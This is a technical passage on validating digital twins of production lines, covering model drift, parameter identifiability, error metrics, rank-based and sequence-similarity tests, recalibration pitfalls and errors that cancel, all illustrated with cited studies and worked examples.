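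Other changes are sudden. A technician fits new pads or tightens a belt, and the machine works better than it does in simulation. The factory introduces a cover that weighs 20 percent more, which raises the force on the gripper by the same proportion. An update to the robot's software changes how closely the arm follows the corners of its path, so it passes nearer to the safety guard. None of these changes is a fault in the plant, and the people who make them may not know that a simulation depends on what they changed.

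Savolainen and Knudsen warn that production data goes out of date because processes keep evolving, and they recommend keeping a version history of the twin. A live data link can update station 2's cycle time, which the controller records, but not the friction of the pads, which nobody measures. Measured values can also lag. If a repair cuts station 3's time from 13 seconds to 11, a 30-day average will still show 12.3 seconds ten days later. Detecting drift therefore requires regularly comparing the twin with the plant, whereas engineers have traditionally validated a simulation once, during or soon after development.

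### Starter motors at Karlsruhe

Klein and Furmans (2026), in *A study on the predictive capabilities of digital twins for object transfers*, measured the difference between a physical line and its simulation for a task that looks simple. In a demonstration factory at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, a mobile robot carries used starter motors between stations. It docks at a fixed conveyor, and the motor moves from the robot's belts to the conveyor's without a tray. The ends of the belts are round, so there is always a gap between them where a badly placed motor can get stuck. Klein and Furmans wanted the digital twin to predict the best placement for each motor.

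Klein and Furmans scanned 37 different motors with a laser and modelled them in a physics simulator as rigid objects with evenly distributed mass. They then ran 200 physical transfers with four of the motors, of which 135 succeeded. During these runs, cameras measured how far the robot was from its intended position after docking. Its sideways and lengthwise errors were correlated, and its angle errors tended toward one side. An input model with independent errors centred on zero would have missed both patterns, so they fitted a joint distribution to the measurements.

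Next they tuned the simulation to reproduce the 200 results, mainly by adjusting the friction and the starting width of the gap. They simulated the full set 30 times for each combination of settings, because the physics software could give different results from the same inputs. The best combination gave these average results:

| | Simulation predicted success | Simulation predicted failure |
|---|---|---|
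| Physical transfer succeeded | 105.5 | 29.5 |
| Physical transfer failed | 18.0 | 47.0 |

The simulation was right in 76 percent of cases, but predicting success every time would have been right in 67.5 percent. Klein and Furmans had also tuned the simulation on these same transfers, which tends to inflate the score. They favoured settings that gave few false predictions of success, yet the simulation still predicted success for 18 of the 65 transfers that failed.

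In the main test, Klein and Furmans simulated 924 placements of each of the 37 motors 50 times, or about 1.7 million transfers in total. They smoothed the results so that a placement scored well only if slightly different angles did too, partly because a robot can't place a motor at an exact angle. They then tried each motor's best-scoring and worst-scoring placements 20 times each on the physical equipment. The simulated and physical success rates differed significantly for 12 of the 37 best placements and 17 of the 37 worst. Smaller differences could have gone unnoticed with so few physical attempts. By their statistical method, for example, 50 successes out of 50 in simulation and 18 out of 20 on the equipment would not differ significantly.

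Some of the causes were visible. The mass of a real motor isn't evenly distributed, so some motors touched the belts at different points from their models. One motor had a flexible part and another had a cable tie, and the scans had turned both into rigid shapes. In three cases the physics software mishandled the contact at the gap and threw the simulated motor into the air, which is a computational error rather than a wrong description of the plant. Klein and Furmans say that several errors may overlap, which makes the exact cause of each case hard to identify. A line that handles identical housings should be easier to simulate than one with 37 different used motors, so these error rates don't apply to factories in general.

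### Why more detail doesn't always help

Adding missing details to the simulation, such as the flexible parts or the true distribution of mass, also adds parameters that someone has to estimate, and the available data may not be enough to determine them.

A model is identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024), a case study of power systems, describes this as a question of whether different parameters always produce different behaviour. If they don't, nobody can infer the parameters from the behaviour. Even when they do, noisy measurements may leave the values very uncertain.

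The curing oven is a simple example. With the heating off, its temperature follows

T(t) − T_room = (T(0) − T_room) e^(−ht/C).

Only the ratio h/C appears in the formula, so an oven with h = 5 and C = 5,000 cools exactly like one with h = 6 and C = 6,000. No number of cooling records could distinguish them, but a single test with the heating on could. At 600 watts, the first settles 120 degrees above room temperature and the second 100.

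Large models have the same problem in a less obvious form. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) tested for it in climate models, using artificial observations generated with known parameter values. Many other combinations of values fitted the observations about as well, and adding information about changes over time and with height left the range about as broad. *Embedding Model-form Uncertainty in Probabilistic Calibration of Digital Twins for Bridges* (2026) warns that adjusting the assumed positions of sensors can compensate for errors elsewhere in the model, so it recommends estimating the positions before the other parameters.

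The same mathematical difficulty arises in factories, though neither study concerns them. At station 2, engineers could adjust the cover's mass and the arm's friction together until the simulated movement matched the recorded one, and still have both values wrong. Weighing the cover would be safer. The two errors may stop cancelling when the arm runs faster, and past data can't rule that out. *Calibrating Over-Parametrized Simulation Models* (2021) compares this with overfitting in machine learning, where developers can test a model on data they held back. Engineers simulating a new setting have no data from it to test against.

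More detail also takes more computing time. Wiedemann (2026), in *Simulation in Robotics Between Expectation and Reality*, considers it infeasible to simulate the physics of a whole material-flow system. Klein and Furmans caution that further modelling may bring only marginal improvements. Detail is most likely to help when engineers can measure it separately, as they could with the balance of a starter motor.

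### When a coarse model is enough

A wide gap doesn't matter if it wouldn't change the decision. The faster arm's 27 percent gain shrinks to 8 percent if station 3 takes 13 seconds instead of 11, and to nothing if it takes 14 or more. If the change costs nothing and any extra output is welcome, the engineer needs to know only that station 3 takes less than 14 seconds. If the change requires a new motor that pays for itself only above a 15 percent gain, station 3 must take less than about 12.2 seconds, so the motor would pay for itself at 11 seconds but not at 13.

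Coarse models can be enough to find the slowest station, compare buffer sizes or choose the order of jobs, provided the options differ by more than the model's likely error. They also suit some slow processes. Savolainen and Knudsen point out that in plants that handle large masses of material, intermediate storage can delay the effect of a change by minutes or days, and small adjustments may have no visible effect. Simulating such a plant second by second would add little. Coarse models are unsuitable for checking grip or clearance.

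Savolainen and Knudsen recommend that companies starting out build simple twins with limited data and a clear use. They cite a review in which only three of 92 papers suggested that a twin's level of detail should depend on its purpose. But they think the greatest value comes from coordinating the detailed behaviour of individual machines, which a coarse model of the whole plant can't do. They therefore propose building twins from modules whose level of detail engineers can adjust separately.

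## Measuring the gap between simulation and plant

Engineers have to measure how large a coarse model's errors are to know whether it is good enough. They usually start by comparing its output with the plant's records for the same period.

### What an average error hides

Let y_t be the number of parts the three-station line makes in hour t, and p_t the number its twin predicted. Over n hours, the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root-mean-square error (RMSE) are

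MAE = (1/n) Σ |y_t − p_t|

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (y_t − p_t)²].

Both are in parts per hour. Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight, so the RMSE rises faster than the MAE when a few hours go badly wrong. Here are four invented eight-hour shifts with the same MAE:

| Error in each hour (plant minus twin) | Mean error | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 every hour | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| +4 and −4 in turn | 0 | 4 | 4 |
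| 0 for seven hours, then −32 | −4 | 4 | 11.3 |
| −1, −1, −2, −3, −5, −6, −7, −7 | −4 | 4 | 4.7 |

On the first shift, the twin always predicts too much, which an engineer could correct by subtracting four. On the second, the errors cancel out over the shift. The mean error separates these two cases, but the MAE and RMSE don't. The RMSE picks out the third shift, where something probably broke in the last hour. On the fourth, the twin gets steadily worse. If the tolerance is 5 parts an hour, the average passes although the last three hours fail. A plot of the errors in time order would show this.

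Factories use summaries of this kind. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (Mertens and Denil, 2025) describes earlier work by Overbeck and colleagues on a production system for car parts. Overbeck's group compared the number of parts produced with the number simulated, using a normalised RMSE among other measures, and updated the model when the error passed a threshold.

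Both summaries also include the plant's own randomness in the error. If hourly output varies with a standard deviation of 6 parts, a perfect twin that predicts the true mean still has an RMSE of about 6. One remedy is to divide each error by σ, the standard deviation of the twin's repeated runs for that hour. An error of 10 parts is unremarkable when σ is 12 (a ratio of 0.8) but alarming when σ is 2 (a ratio of 5). The ratio is misleading when σ is close to zero, because even a trivial error then produces a huge value.

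### One observation for each prediction

A twin that includes randomness predicts a distribution of outputs, but the plant produces only one. Engineers can simulate the same day a thousand times but can't repeat it in the plant, because starting conditions change. The line might start Monday with full buffers and an experienced worker at station 3, and Tuesday with empty buffers and a backlog of a different product.

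Traditional tests of a simulation need many observations under the same conditions. With only one observation per condition, it is hard to tell whether a mismatch comes from a bad prediction or from chance. Rhodes-Leader and Nelson (2023), in *Tracking and Detecting Systematic Errors in Digital Twins*, point out that a poor result can follow even when the twin recommends the best available decision. They compare the problem to quality control, where inspectors try to notice a real fault quickly without reacting to normal variation. But each of the plant's outputs comes from its own distribution, so engineers can't plot the raw outputs on one chart and look for outliers.

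### Ranks that should be evenly spread

Rhodes-Leader and Nelson's solution is to convert every output to a common scale. For shift t, let F_t(y) be the probability, according to the twin, that the line makes y parts or fewer. Once the shift is over and the actual output y_t is known, engineers calculate

U_t = F_t(y_t).

The probability integral transform converts the plant's actual output to its rank within the twin's predicted distribution. A rank of 0.6 means that the twin's predicted probability of an output that low or lower was 60 percent.

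If the twin is right, the ranks are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because outputs should fall below the twin's 10th percentile 10 percent of the time, and likewise for every other percentile. This holds even if every shift starts from a different state, so one test can combine ranks from quite different shifts.

In practice, engineers estimate F_t by simulating the shift many times from its recorded starting state. If 600 of 1,000 simulated shifts produce no more parts than the line did on Monday, Monday's rank is 0.6. Suppose the next four shifts have ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Five perfectly evenly spaced ranks would lie at the midpoints of five equal intervals:

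| Observed rank | Even spacing | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

The mean distance is 1.45/5 = 0.29. Even a perfect twin would average about 0.13, because five random ranks are rarely evenly spaced. All five outputs were in the upper half of the twin's predictions, which suggests that the twin predicts too low.

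But five points are too few for a firm conclusion. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of uniformity, uses the largest gap between the share of ranks observed below some value and the share expected below it. Here 60 percent of the ranks should be below 0.6 and none are, so the gap is 0.6. A correct twin would produce a gap at least that large about 3 percent of the time, so an engineer using the usual 5 percent level would reject the twin. If Monday's rank had been 0.55, the figure would have been 6 percent and the twin would have passed. Five shifts in one week may also share a cause, such as an unusually fast worker, and would then provide less evidence than five independent observations.

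Using data from more shifts makes the test more sensitive, but slowly. If the twin's predictions are too low by half a standard deviation, the gap will be about 0.2 in the long run. With five shifts, the test rejects the twin at the 5 percent level only if the gap reaches 0.56. With 50 shifts, which take ten working weeks at one shift a day, the threshold falls to 0.19.

The pattern of the ranks also helps diagnose what is wrong with the twin. Ranks crowded near both 0 and 1 mean that its predictions are too narrow, so the plant's results often fall at or beyond either end of the predicted range. Ranks crowded around 0.5 mean that the predictions are too wide. In Rhodes-Leader and Nelson's experience, an error in the spread is considerably harder to detect than an error in the mean.

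### How many simulation runs the ranks need

The accuracy of a rank depends on the estimate of F_t used to compute it. With 100 simulated shifts, engineers can be at least 95 percent confident that the estimated rank is within 0.14 of the true one, and 10,000 shifts reduce that margin to 0.014.

Rhodes-Leader and Nelson tried three ways of testing the ranks on artificial data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was the least sensitive to the number of runs. The Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to ranks near 0 and 1, had the correct rate of false alarms only with 10,000 runs. The same was true of a simple control chart that raises an alarm when any rank is extremely close to 0 or 1.

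With 100 simulation runs per decision, the control chart raises too many false alarms. After 100 decisions, its limits are 0.00025 and 0.99975. The smallest rank above zero is 0.01, so the chart raises an alarm whenever the plant's output is lower than every simulated output or at least as high as all of them. This happens about 2 percent of the time even for a perfect twin. Over 100 decisions, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 86 percent, when it should be 5 percent.

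The runs used for the ranks must also be separate from those used to choose the decision, because the best of many simulated settings tends to look better than it is.

The method also has two conditions on the outputs. They should be effectively continuous, like a cost or a delay. Parts per shift is close enough on a line that makes about 2,000, but a plant that makes four batches a shift would have many ties. The outputs must also be independent of each other once the starting states are taken into account. A simulation never receives the complete state of a plant, and if it leaves out something that persists from shift to shift, such as a worn tool, the errors will persist too.

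### Several outputs at once

A plant manager usually cares about more than one output. *Digital Twin Validation with Multi-Epoch, Multi-Variate Output Data* (He, Rhodes-Leader and Song) extends the method to several outputs. It first tests the ranks of each output separately, then whether the outputs vary together in the plant as they do in the twin.

The second step can reveal errors that the first misses. Suppose the delays at stations 2 and 3 each follow the predicted distribution. In the twin, a long delay at one station usually comes with a short delay at the other, but in the plant both are long on the same days. Each station's delays pass when tested separately, yet the plant has far more very late orders than the twin predicts. He and colleagues combine evidence from different shifts by assuming that this relationship between the ranks stays the same across shifts, even when the outputs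 change.

Testing more outputs also produces more false alarms. With ten independent outputs, each tested at the 5 percent level, a perfect twin fails at least one test 40 percent of the time. The simplest correction is to test each output at the 0.5 percent level, but this makes real errors harder to detect, particularly when the outputs are related. He and colleagues therefore use a less conservative correction that accounts for those relationships.

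Sürer, Chen and Shashaani (2025) use prediction intervals to check a twin's parameters. An interval with 90 percent coverage should contain the plant's output nine times in ten. If the output falls outside the interval in four out of ten shifts, the parameters are probably out of date, since a correct twin would miss four or more times only about 1 percent of the time.

### Comparing sequences of events

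Waiting ten weeks to find out whether a model is valid is too slow if the plant changes every month. But a shift that yields one total also yields thousands of records of parts entering and leaving stations. In *Online Validation of Digital Twins for Manufacturing Systems*, Lugaresi, Gangemi and colleagues compare these records with the simulation's. They turn both into sequences, score their similarity from 0 to 1, and treat the model as valid if the score is above a threshold.

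One of their measures uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of events that appears in the same order in both records, with other events allowed in between. Two events match only if they are of the same kind and less than δ seconds apart. Here is a short example from the three-station line, in which a screw jams at station 3 and the simulation doesn't include the jam:

| Position | Plant | Simulation |
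|---|---|---|
| 1 | Station 2 finishes, 0 s | Station 2 finishes, 0 s |
| 2 | Station 3 starts, 1 s | Station 3 starts, 1 s |
| 3 | Station 2 finishes, 14 s | Station 3 finishes, 12 s |
| 4 | Station 3 finishes, 18 s | Station 2 finishes, 14 s |
| 5 | Station 3 starts, 19 s | Station 3 starts, 15 s |
| 6 | Station 3 finishes, 30 s | Station 3 finishes, 26 s |

Let L(i, j) be the number of matches in the best alignment of the plant's first i events with the simulation's first j. It is zero when i or j is zero. Otherwise,

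- if events i and j match, L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1
- if they don't, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1).

With δ at 5 seconds, the first two events match, so L(2, 2) = 2. The plant's third event matches the simulation's fourth, so L(3, 4) = 3. The plant's fourth event has no match, because station 3 finishes at 12 seconds in the simulation, six seconds earlier than in the plant. The fifth and sixth events are each four seconds late, which is within the limit, so L(5, 5) = 4 and L(6, 6) = 5. Dividing L(6, 6) by the length of the shorter sequence gives a similarity of 5/6, or 0.83.

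The result depends heavily on δ. Lugaresi and colleagues tried values of 10, 30 and 50 percent of the average time between finished parts. With a part every 14 seconds, 10 percent is 1.4 seconds. The last two matches then fail, and the similarity drops to 0.5. At 50 percent, or 7 seconds, the similarity is still 0.83. Station 3's late finish is then close enough in time to match, but counting it would mean giving up the match for station 2, because the two events happened in the opposite order.

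A second measure applies the same idea to numbers, such as the times between finished parts, and counts two numbers as equal if they are close enough. The third is dynamic time warping. It pairs each number in one sequence with one or more numbers in the other, keeps them in order, and finds the pairing with the smallest total difference. Lugaresi and colleagues first divide all the numbers by the largest one, then compute

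similarity = 1 − (total difference / length of the longer sequence).

Suppose the plant's times between parts are 14, 14, 20 and 14 seconds, and the simulation's are all 14. The 20 has to pair with a 14, a difference of 6/20 = 0.3, so the similarity is 1 − 0.3/4 = 0.925. If the simulation instead gives 14, 20, 14 and 14, the two 20s can pair with each other and the similarity is 1, although comparing the times position by position would give a mean error of 3 seconds. Tolerating this shift suits a production line, where it rarely matters whether a stoppage delays the second part or the third.

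### What the sequence measures missed

Lugaresi and colleagues tested the three measures using two simulations of a five-station line. One stood in for the plant, and they introduced errors into the other. They generated the simulated times in correlation with the recorded ones, so that random sampling wouldn't obscure the comparison between them.

Changing a station's mean processing time by 5 or 20 percent had a significant effect on all three measures, but increasing the standard deviation by 20 percent, or doubling it, did not. The article gives the original standard deviation as 0.07 seconds in a table and 0.7 in the text, for a station with a mean of 5 seconds, so it isn't clear how demanding the second test was. If the figure in the table is correct, even a doubling would be hard to detect with any method.

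Errors at a station that didn't limit the line's output could also go unnoticed. Likewise, on the three-station line, station 3 can slow from 11 seconds to 13 while station 2 takes 14, and the line will still finish a part every 14 seconds.

Lugaresi and colleagues also changed the number of pallets in the model. The line had 15 carrying parts around it, and the similarity fell when the model had only 12 or 7. They then changed the blocking rule, which sets when a station may start work if the next buffer is full. The two subsequence measures detected this change, but dynamic time warping didn't. When the model already had the wrong number of pallets, changing the blocking rule made no detectable difference. A low similarity therefore shows that something is wrong, but gives little idea of how many errors there are.

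### A slowdown on the laboratory line

Lugaresi, Gangemi and colleagues (2022), in *Online Validation of Simulation-Based Digital Twins Exploiting Time Series Analysis*, tried dynamic time warping on physical equipment, the two-station LEGO line whose second station wears and slows down. Every minute, the software used the last ten minutes of data to compare the pallets' travel times around the line with the twin's.

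A similarity above 0.92 counted as "valid", and anything lower produced a warning. After three warnings in a row, the software labelled the model "not valid" and fitted new processing times to the last ten minutes of data, so the update could not come until at least two minutes after the first warning.

The check worked. The similarity fell gradually as recent data replaced the old, the third warning triggered an update, and the refitted model passed. But Station 2's average processing time had more than tripled, from 3.3 seconds to 11.3, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the method would detect a slowdown of 5 or 10 percent. The line is also fast, with up to about 110 pallets passing in ten minutes before the slowdown. The three-station line makes about 43 parts in that time, and a plant that makes one part an hour would need a much longer window.

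The threshold of 0.92 came from earlier trials on the same line. He and colleagues object that such thresholds are hard to set and interpret. An engineer who uses a 5 percent test knows how often it will reject a correct twin, but can learn this for the 0.92 threshold only by watching a healthy line long enough to count the false alarms. The 2023 article suggests starting from the similarity of a model known to be valid, allowing a drop of, say, 5 percent, and revising the limit as new data arrives.

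### Continuous checks on a model crane

Engineers can repeat checks like these for as long as the plant runs, a practice researchers call continuous validation. Mertens and Denil studied it on a laboratory model of a harbour crane, about a tenth of full size, that lifts a small container, carries it sideways and lowers it. They treated each trip as an experiment in which the controller planned a path, the crane followed it, and the software compared the measured movement with a simulation of the same path.

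Because the crane's simulation is physics-based, Mertens and Denil avoided dynamic time warping, which discounts delays. They needed to detect delays because a container that swings at the wrong moment can hit something. They used the RMSE and four other measures that compare the crane and the simulation at the same instant. Two of the four divide each error by the spread of the simulated runs, and the other two express it as a percentage of the predicted value. Mertens and Denil applied all five measures to the cart's position, its speed and the angle of the hoisting rope.

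For each measure, they set the threshold at the highest value seen in ten normal trips. They wanted to imitate worn bearings, which would keep the cart from reaching its planned speed. Tightening screws on the cart would have slowed it, but they couldn't reliably return the screws to their original position, so they left the crane alone and raised the top speed in its model. The crane made ten trips at each of five error sizes: 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent. The table shows the smallest error that each measure detected:

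| Measure | Position | Speed | Rope angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Mean error relative to spread | 10% | 10% | Unreliable below 20% |
| Total error relative to spread | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Average percentage error | 2% | 5% | Not properly detected |
| Maximum percentage error | Not detected | Larger errors only | Larger errors only |

Average percentage error was the best measure for the cart's position, where it detected a 2 percent fault. It failed on the rope angle, where RMSE could still detect faults of 15 percent.

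Mertens and Denil had not seen this in their earlier simulation. They had simulated ropes up to 10 percent too long or too short, and all five measures responded as expected. With a rope 10 percent longer, each swing of the container takes about 5 percent longer, because the time per swing grows with the square root of the length. On the physical crane, with a different fault and noisier measurements, some of the same measures barely changed. Mertens and Denil suspect that the way they created the fault contributed, because changing the model's top speed also changed the path it planned, and each path may need its own thresholds.

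The study measured how large a fault had to be to be detected, not how long detection took. The software checks each trip after it ends, so a large enough fault could show up on the next trip, but one that grows slowly takes longer. If the cart's top speed fell by 1 percent a month, the position figures suggest that the average percentage error would reveal the drop after about two months and the RMSE after about ten.

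### False alarms and late detection

A healthy plant sometimes departs from its twin by chance, so any threshold tight enough to catch small faults quickly will also raise false alarms. If the threshold is the highest value from ten normal trips, the next normal trip has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it. For a crane that makes 100 trips a day, a single measure could raise about nine false alarms a day, and Mertens and Denil had fifteen combinations of measure and quantity. They suggest a majority vote among the measures, which would reduce the effect of one stray result.

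Requiring several warnings in a row, as on the laboratory line, has a similar effect. Suppose a valid twin falls below the threshold in 5 percent of its one-minute checks. Acting on every warning would mean 24 false alarms in an eight-hour shift. If the checks were independent, three warnings in a row would occur only about once in 140 hours. However, real faults would take longer to detect. If a fault pushes the similarity below the threshold half the time, the first warning comes after two minutes on average, and the third in a row comes after 14 minutes.

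The checks on the laboratory line weren't independent, because each ten-minute window shared nine minutes with the one before. One unusual minute could affect ten checks, so three false warnings in a row would be more common than calculated.

The window length involves the same choice. Suppose station 2 slows suddenly from 14 seconds to 16. Three minutes later, a ten-minute average shows only about 14.5 seconds. A three-minute average shows 16 but rests on only 11 parts, so one jam could distort it badly.

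Whether a false alarm or a missed fault matters more depends on how people use the alarm and the twin's predictions. A false alarm that only starts a recalculation wastes some computing time, but if each alarm stops the line, a few false ones a week may lead operators to switch the alarm off. A missed fault is worse when people are about to act on the twin's predictions, and Lugaresi and colleagues warn that accepting an invalid model as valid can have fatal consequences.

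### How recalibration can hide a fault

When a check fails, many systems automatically recalibrate the twin by searching for the parameter values that minimise the squared differences between simulated and measured behaviour.

Mertens and Denil did this for the crane's top speed, which they had measured as 0.282 metres per second. The estimates depended on where the search started. When it started from the speed in the plan, they averaged 0.294, with a standard deviation of 0.024. Mertens and Denil describe this as 2.4 percent too high, although these figures give about 4 percent. When the search started 10 percent lower, the average was 0.279, about 1 percent too low, and the estimates varied less than half as much. Mertens and Denil note that software could look up the highest measured speed in the database instead of searching for it.

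Friction and stiffness are harder to look up, and wrong values may fit the data as well as the right ones, as with the curing oven's heat loss. In an example in *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, calibration estimated a 5.45-kilogram mass at 5.01 kilograms because the lower value compensated for something the model left out.

Even a perfect recalibration can hide a fault, because it removes the discrepancy between the twin and the machine without repairing the machine. On the laboratory line, the refitted twin counted as valid again while station 2 was still taking more than three times as long as it should. A separate performance check found the slowdown, which the validity check alone would have missed, and the system then compared repair options.

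A slow fault is even easier to miss. Suppose station 2 takes 0.1 seconds longer every week and the twin is refitted every weekend. The twin stays accurate, so the gap never grows large enough to trigger a warning. After 40 weeks, station 2 takes 18 seconds, and the line's output has fallen 22 percent, from 257 parts an hour to 200.

Engineers can guard against this by keeping the original parameter values and limiting how far the fitted ones may move. In this example, a limit of 15 seconds for station 2 would trigger an alert after ten weeks, but someone would still have to find the cause. Hua, Lazarova-Molnar and Francis (2022), in *Validation of Digital Twins*, point out that a twin can also become invalid because managers have deliberately changed how the plant runs. Such a change may call for new measurements and new performance standards instead of a repair.

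Simulation can help with the diagnosis. Lugaresi and Vangheluwe describe running many copies of the model, each with a different fault added, and seeing which one best reproduces the plant's behaviour. For station 2, one copy might have a worn gripper and another a slow motor. This method can only identify faults that someone has thought to include, and it can't distinguish between faults with the same symptoms. If no parameter values make the twin match the plant, the plant's structure has probably changed, and engineers need a different model.

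### What a validity report should state

Because a twin is valid only for a stated purpose and range of conditions, a written validity report should state at least the purpose, range, metric, tolerance and date. For the three-station line it might read:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Predicting output per hour, to choose buffer sizes and schedules |
| Range | Station 2 at 13 to 15 seconds per part; current housings and covers; day shift |
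| Metric | Mean absolute error in parts per hour, over 50 shifts |
| Tolerance | 5 parts an hour; measured error 4.1 |
| Date | Data from 1 July to 8 September 2026; last recalibrated 30 June |

The metric should come with the amount of data behind it, since an error measured over five shifts is much less certain than one measured over 50. Giving the measured error next to the tolerance is more useful than calling the twin "valid", because a reader with a stricter requirement can see whether the twin meets it.

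The date matters because of drift. Hua and colleagues warn that the plant may have changed even by the time a twin returns its results. A report could also list events that would invalidate it early, such as an update to the robot's software.

The proposed 10 seconds for station 2 is outside the range in this example, so the measured error of 4.1 parts an hour doesn't apply to it.

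## Why a twin that matches the past can be wrong about a change

Two errors in a twin can cancel out, so its predictions match the plant's records until someone changes the plant. *Subtrace-Conditional Validation of Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li, 2026) gives a simple example with one machine and one queue. Parts arrive at random times, wait their turn and leave once the machine has processed them. In the "real" system, which was itself a simulation, parts arrived at an average rate of 1 a minute and the machine could process 2 a minute. The model set both rates 0.5 too high, at 1.5 and 2.5.

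Ghasemloo and colleagues ran the real system 40 times for 600 minutes each and recorded the average waiting time in every run. They used the probability integral transform to rank each average within the model's predictions. The ranks were nearly evenly spread, with a p-value of 0.758. A correct model would produce ranks at least that uneven about three times in four, so an engineer using this test would have accepted the wrong model.

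### Two errors that cancel

For a queue of this kind, the mean time a part spends in the system, including both waiting and processing, is

W = 1 / (μ − λ),

where λ is the arrival rate and μ the processing rate. Both pairs of rates differ by 1, so both give a mean of 1 minute. Ghasemloo and colleagues call their output the waiting time in the queue, but the match is exact only for the total time. The mean wait before processing is λ/μ times W, which is 0.5 minutes in the real system and 0.6 in the model. Averages over 600 minutes vary by only about 0.1 minutes from run to run, so 40 runs would probably have revealed that difference. The experiment presumably measured the total time.

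The article doesn't go on to change the system, but the formula shows what would happen if someone did:

| Arrival and processing rates | Now | 60% more arrivals | Machine 20% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 a minute | 1 min | 2.5 min | 0.71 min |
| 1.5 and 2.5 a minute | 1 min | 10 min | 0.67 min |

With 60 percent more arrivals, the wrong model predicts 10 minutes when the real system would take 2.5, so a plant might reject a change that would have worked. The opposite mistake is worse. Suppose the twin assumes that 1 part arrives per minute and the line can process 2, but the real rates are 1.5 and 2.5. With 60 percent more arrivals, the twin predicts 2.5 minutes and the line takes 10. With 70 percent more, the twin predicts 3.3 minutes, but the line receives 2.55 parts a minute and can process only 2.5, so its queue keeps growing.

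The same wrong model predicts the effect of a faster machine almost correctly. Its error depends on which change the engineer proposes, and the engineer can't tell this from how well the model matches present output.

Counting parts would have revealed the error in this model, since it handles about 900 parts in 600 minutes and the real system handles about 600. But engineers who tune a twin to match one output can easily end up with a wrong pair of rates, because any two rates that differ by 1 fit equally well. A larger line has more inputs whose errors can cancel out.

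### Testing inputs separately

*Digital Twin Validation* (Wild, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2024) lists a related principle from the simulation literature, the "double validation problem". Comparing a model's outputs with the real system's is a fair test only if someone has also checked that the inputs to both match.

Ghasemloo and colleagues check the inputs by replaying part of the record. In one test, they gave the model the recorded arrivals and let it generate the processing times. In another, they did the reverse. They then ranked the real outputs as before:

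| Arrivals | Processing times | Mean distance from even spacing | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulated | 0.038 | 0.758 |
| Recorded | Simulated | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Simulated | Recorded | 0.50 | below 0.001 |

The largest possible distance is 0.5, which occurs when every rank is at the same end of the scale. Both distances are so large because replacing one simulated input with recorded data removes one of two errors that had cancelled each other. By the formula for W, recorded arrivals at 1 a minute and simulated processing at 2.5 give a mean of 0.67 minutes, so the real system looks too slow. Simulated arrivals at 1.5 and recorded processing at 2 give up to 2 minutes, so the real system looks too fast.

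The method needs records of each input. A plant that logs only when parts enter and leave a station can't separate processing time from time spent blocked by a full buffer. The records can also run out. In this example, the model generates about 900 arrivals but has only about 600 recorded processing times, so the remaining processing times have to come from the input model that the test is meant to check. Ghasemloo and colleagues advise interpreting such results with care.

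The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Each input can be simulated or recorded, so four inputs need 15 tests and ten need 1,023, excluding the case where every input is recorded. With the simplest correction for false alarms, each of the 1,023 tests would count as a failure only if its p-value were below 0.00005. To find the source of a mismatch among many inputs, Ghasemloo and colleagues suggest running a selected fraction of the combinations.

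In their second experiment, they tried to locate an error on a simulated line with three stations and limited buffers. They divided a 12-hour day into half-hour periods, started the twin from the line's recorded state in each period, and compared the share of jobs turned away because the first buffer was full. The twin had the correct arrival rates and the correct times for stations 1 and 3, but its mean time for station 2 was 2 minutes instead of 1. The mismatch was much smaller whenever recorded times replaced the simulated ones at station 2, and a statistical ranking of the four inputs also identified station 2 as the main cause. Several small errors at once would be harder to separate than this single large error in an otherwise perfect model.

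The method assumes that the model's structure, meaning the rules that turn arrivals and processing times into queues and output, is correct. If it is, a run that uses recorded values for every input must reproduce the plant's output, so Ghasemloo and colleagues leave that run out. It would be worth including on a physical line, where any mismatch must come from the structure or from faulty records, because the run doesn't use the input models.

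Even a perfect match with past data would test only the parts of the twin's structure that mattered during the recorded period. For example, replaying past shifts wouldn't reveal that the operator beside station 3 can't keep up with the crooked covers from a faster arm.

### Conditions that the records don't cover

Two models can fit the same records but give different predictions for a proposed change. For the gripper at station 2, models with friction coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4 both predict that the cover stays in place at any cycle of 11 seconds or longer. If the line has only ever run at 13 to 15 seconds, both models fit its records equally well, but at 10 seconds one predicts a firm grip and the other a dropped cover.

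Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins*, prove a general version of this for systems with feedback. Under stated conditions, two systems can give the same results in every experiment in a finite set and still respond differently to a change outside that set. More tests of the same kind can't settle how a system would respond to that change, so someone has to assume something about how the system works, such as that force grows with the square of speed. The paper is theoretical and uses synthetic examples.

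In one of their examples, two quantities influence each other, as the speeds of two linked machines might. They construct two systems with identical records, in which the quantities have a correlation of 0.5. Raising the second quantity by one unit raises the first by 0.2 in one system and 0.4 in the other. An engineer who took the correlation as the effect would expect a rise of 0.5, which is wrong for both systems.

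A twin that matches the mean and variance of real data can still be wrong about extremes. For example, a normal distribution and a shifted exponential one can have the same mean and standard deviation, but the chance of a value more than two standard deviations above the mean is 2.3 percent in the first and 5.0 percent in the second. If delays follow the exponential distribution and the twin assumes the normal one, it could predict the average delay correctly and still miss more than half of the very late orders.

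Collecting more records of normal production doesn't solve the problem, because people had reasons for running the plant as they did. Suppose operators run station 2 at 13 seconds when the covers are dry and at 15 when they are oily. The arm drops 1 cover in 1,000 at the faster setting and 4 in 1,000 at the slower one. A twin fitted to these records without data on oil would predict that speeding up the arm reduces drops.

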